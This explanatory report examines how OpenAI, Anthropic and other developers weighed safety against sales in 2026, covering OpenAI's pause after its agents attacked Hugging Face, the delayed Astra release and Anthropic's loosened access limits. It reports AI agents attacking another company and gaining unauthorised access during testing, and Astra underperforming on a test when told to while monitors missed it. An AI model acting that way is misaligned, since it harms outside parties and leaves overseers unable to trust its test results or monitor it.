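After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI made the most costly kind of choice in the table. It immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from working on tasks that let them run code or use tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that meeting the new security standards "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no amount.

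OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs after that. It could still sell its existing models, so the pause cost it little immediate revenue. It will lose revenue later if the next model arrives late or a rival gets ahead.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns for the first time. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and also cited Astra's possible Critical rating for hacking. But the dates suggest that the Hugging Face incident caused the two-week pause. OpenAI described the pause in the past tense on 18 August, so it must have started by about 4 August. The company concluded only on 6 August that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating, so the rating can't explain why the pause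 began, though it may explain why other work remained on hold.

OpenAI's staff may have been another source of pressure. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Several senior people had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Losing researchers is expensive for an AI company, so if Freedman is right, retaining them offset part of the pause's cost.

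Anthropic decided differently in the same week, saying it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report it had published. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to other systems during testing, after staff mistakenly gave them internet access. The two incidents differed enough that both companies' decisions could have been right. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw OpenAI's pause as a positive sign and argued that a delay should be long enough to meet a reasonable safety standard, rather than a fixed length.

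### The delay and release of Astra

OpenAI's framework had a clearer role in Astra's delay. On 7 August the company announced that the model might reach the framework's Critical level for hacking. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had also "voluntarily informed" the government that it would delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*).

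OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra two days later, 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI had not given a launch date, so the delay may have been shorter or longer than 27 days. A four-week delay costs about $460 million in the worked example, but the security work after the Hugging Face attack might have delayed Astra even without the rating.

Most customers got a limited version of OpenAI's first Critical model, without the most advanced hacking skills. This let OpenAI sell the model to the public within a month of first suspecting that it was Critical.

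OpenAI released Astra even though the model's written reasoning was a less reliable guide to misbehaviour than Sol's. When researchers told Astra to do badly on a test, the monitors did not catch it. Companies judge whether a model is dangerous largely by testing it, so a model that can hide its skills could get a lower risk rating than it deserves. That didn't happen with Astra's hacking skills, which OpenAI rated at the highest level.

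OpenAI argued that the problem was manageable because Astra behaved better overall and the monitors had failed mostly when researchers told the model to evade them. It also found no sign that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, which suggests that the model can evade monitoring mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. But the company took the trend seriously and said it needed ways to check a model's alignment that don't rely on its written reasoning, though it started selling Astra without waiting for them.

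### How Anthropic loosened its limits

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on the day OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating, and said the model addressed customers' complaints about price, data retention and safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* contrasted Anthropic's "commercially friendly" message with OpenAI's more sober one. Both companies were preparing to sell shares, so that alone doesn't explain why Anthropic relaxed its limits while OpenAI added new ones.

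The next table shows who could use Anthropic's strongest model for different kinds of work.

| Work | April (Mythos Preview) | June (Fable 5 and Mythos 5) | September (Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding and office work | Not on general sale | Everyone | Everyone |
| Finding flaws in source code | Glasswing partners | Mainly Glasswing partners | Everyone |
| Writing exploits | Glasswing partners | Glasswing partners | Vetted security organisations |
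| Basic questions about health and biology | Not on general sale | Mostly blocked | Mostly allowed |
| Professional biology research | Not on general sale | Blocked, with access planned for a few researchers | First members of a vetted programme |

Some of the loosening came from better classifiers and some from a decision to allow more. In August, Anthropic also began sending flagged biology requests to Claude Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. Customers whose requests were still flagged therefore got better answers than before.

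In September, Anthropic stopped new developer accounts from altering Claude's earlier messages. Rivals can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers, and some had altered these messages to extract the reasoning behind the answers. Anthropic called such copying a safety risk because the copier may release the abilities without safeguards. The measure also protects Anthropic from competitors, so the company had a commercial reason to tighten this limit while relaxing others. The limit on AI developers, which Anthropic kept in June despite the complaints that Goldman reported, could also serve both safety and commercial purposes.

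Vetted access also grew. Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their software, and in October it opened a wider programme to security teams. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) priced Mythos 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 68% less than Anthropic had charged for Mythos Preview seven months earlier. Mythos 5.2 was still available only to vetted organisations.

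### Google, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

Anthropic and OpenAI explained many of these decisions in public. Less is known about how other developers choose between safety and sales. Meta reported an incident similar to those at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), but an incident report doesn't show whether a company gave up sales afterwards. Google is helping Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft write a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale could make future decisions more consistent, but it doesn't commit Google to withholding anything.

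By August, the frontier companies had signed a joint letter on pacing AI development. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the AI developer xAI, later responded favourably to Amodei's call for slower progress. A favourable response requires no sacrifice, so it is weaker evidence of restraint than even a one-week delay.

Moonshot's removal of hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training is the best-documented Chinese case. Moonshot gave up some of the model's hacking ability but did not turn away customers. Anthropic instead kept its model's hacking ability and limited which customers could use it. A single decision by one company does not show how Chinese developers in general behave.

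### Which restrictions lasted

Companies quickly eased restrictions on broad, everyday work. Anthropic kept Mythos-level coding off general sale for nine weeks, and flaw-finding with its strongest model for 21 weeks. Earlier, in 2019, OpenAI initially withheld the text generator GPT-2 because people might use it to produce convincing fake text, then published the full model nine months later.

Restrictions on the most dangerous work have lasted longer. Nearly eight months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic still allowed only vetted customers to write exploits with its strongest model, and still blocked professional biology research for ordinary customers. These limits will probably stay in place as long as each new model is more dangerous than the one before. If Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag is right, they matched Mythos Preview's hacking skill around October.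 But by then Anthropic was selling stronger Mythos models, so it still had more dangerous capabilities to restrict.

Rivals' progress may have led Anthropic to relax its restrictions sooner, but there is little public evidence for this. Anthropic credited customer feedback and better safeguards. Competition could still have played a part, since complaints carry more weight when customers can easily move to OpenAI. OpenAI had also announced monitoring without data retention before Anthropic relaxed its own rule. But OpenAI added restrictions to Astra while Anthropic was relaxing Fable's, which suggests that competition doesn't always push companies towards looser limits.

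Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI permanently gave up a dangerous capability in any of these decisions. Both kept training models with stronger hacking skills, sold access to those skills to approved customers and planned to approve more customers. Moonshot came closer, because Kimi K3.1 Pro will lack what the company left out unless someone trains it further, but it is still much better at hacking than its predecessor. Anthropic's refusal to allow the Pentagon certain uses of Claude is a firmer sacrifice of revenue, but the company did not remove the underlying skills from the model.

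The publicly known cases are probably not typical. A company might drop a project early because it seemed too dangerous, permanently giving up the revenue, and have no reason to tell competitors. It might also keep quiet about a risky model that it released without delay. Withholding Mythos Preview, by contrast, gave Anthropic something impressive to announce. The known cases could therefore either overstate or understate how often companies put safety ahead of sales.

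### What triggered the costly decisions

The main delays had different causes:

| Decision | Main trigger | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview | The company's judgment about hacking | Nine weeks until a limited public version |
| Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Government order | Almost three weeks for Fable 5 |
| OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to approved customers | Government request | OpenAI expected a few weeks |
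| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning | The Hugging Face incident | Two weeks, longer for some runs |
| OpenAI delays Astra | The Preparedness Framework, alongside the security work that followed the incident | Up to about four weeks after the first announcement, plus any earlier delay |

Safety frameworks therefore explain less of the caution than their prominence might suggest. Only Astra's delay followed closely from a published threshold, and OpenAI was already rebuilding its security when it rated Astra Critical. The framework probably still made a difference, because OpenAI had defined Critical years before it had a model that strong, so launching Astra without visible new safeguards would have been embarrassing. Anthropic's policy didn't require its longest delay, which shows that a company can choose to be more careful than its written rules, but also that Anthropic could have decided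 otherwise without breaking them.

All the costly choices that companies made themselves came before a launch or within their research programmes. Among these cases, only the government's order took a model away from paying customers. OpenAI's pause covered training and research, but not sales of GPT-5.6 Sol. The company believed that the model's commercial safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Withdrawing a product is also harder than postponing one, because customers have already built their work around it.

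None of the delays in the table has a publicly known cost. To estimate what OpenAI lost by delaying Astra, an outsider would need to know the planned launch date and how much OpenAI expected to sell in the first few weeks. For Mythos Preview, they would also need to know how many customers Anthropic had enough chips to serve in April. If it could serve only a few hundred, holding the model back may have cost Anthropic very little.
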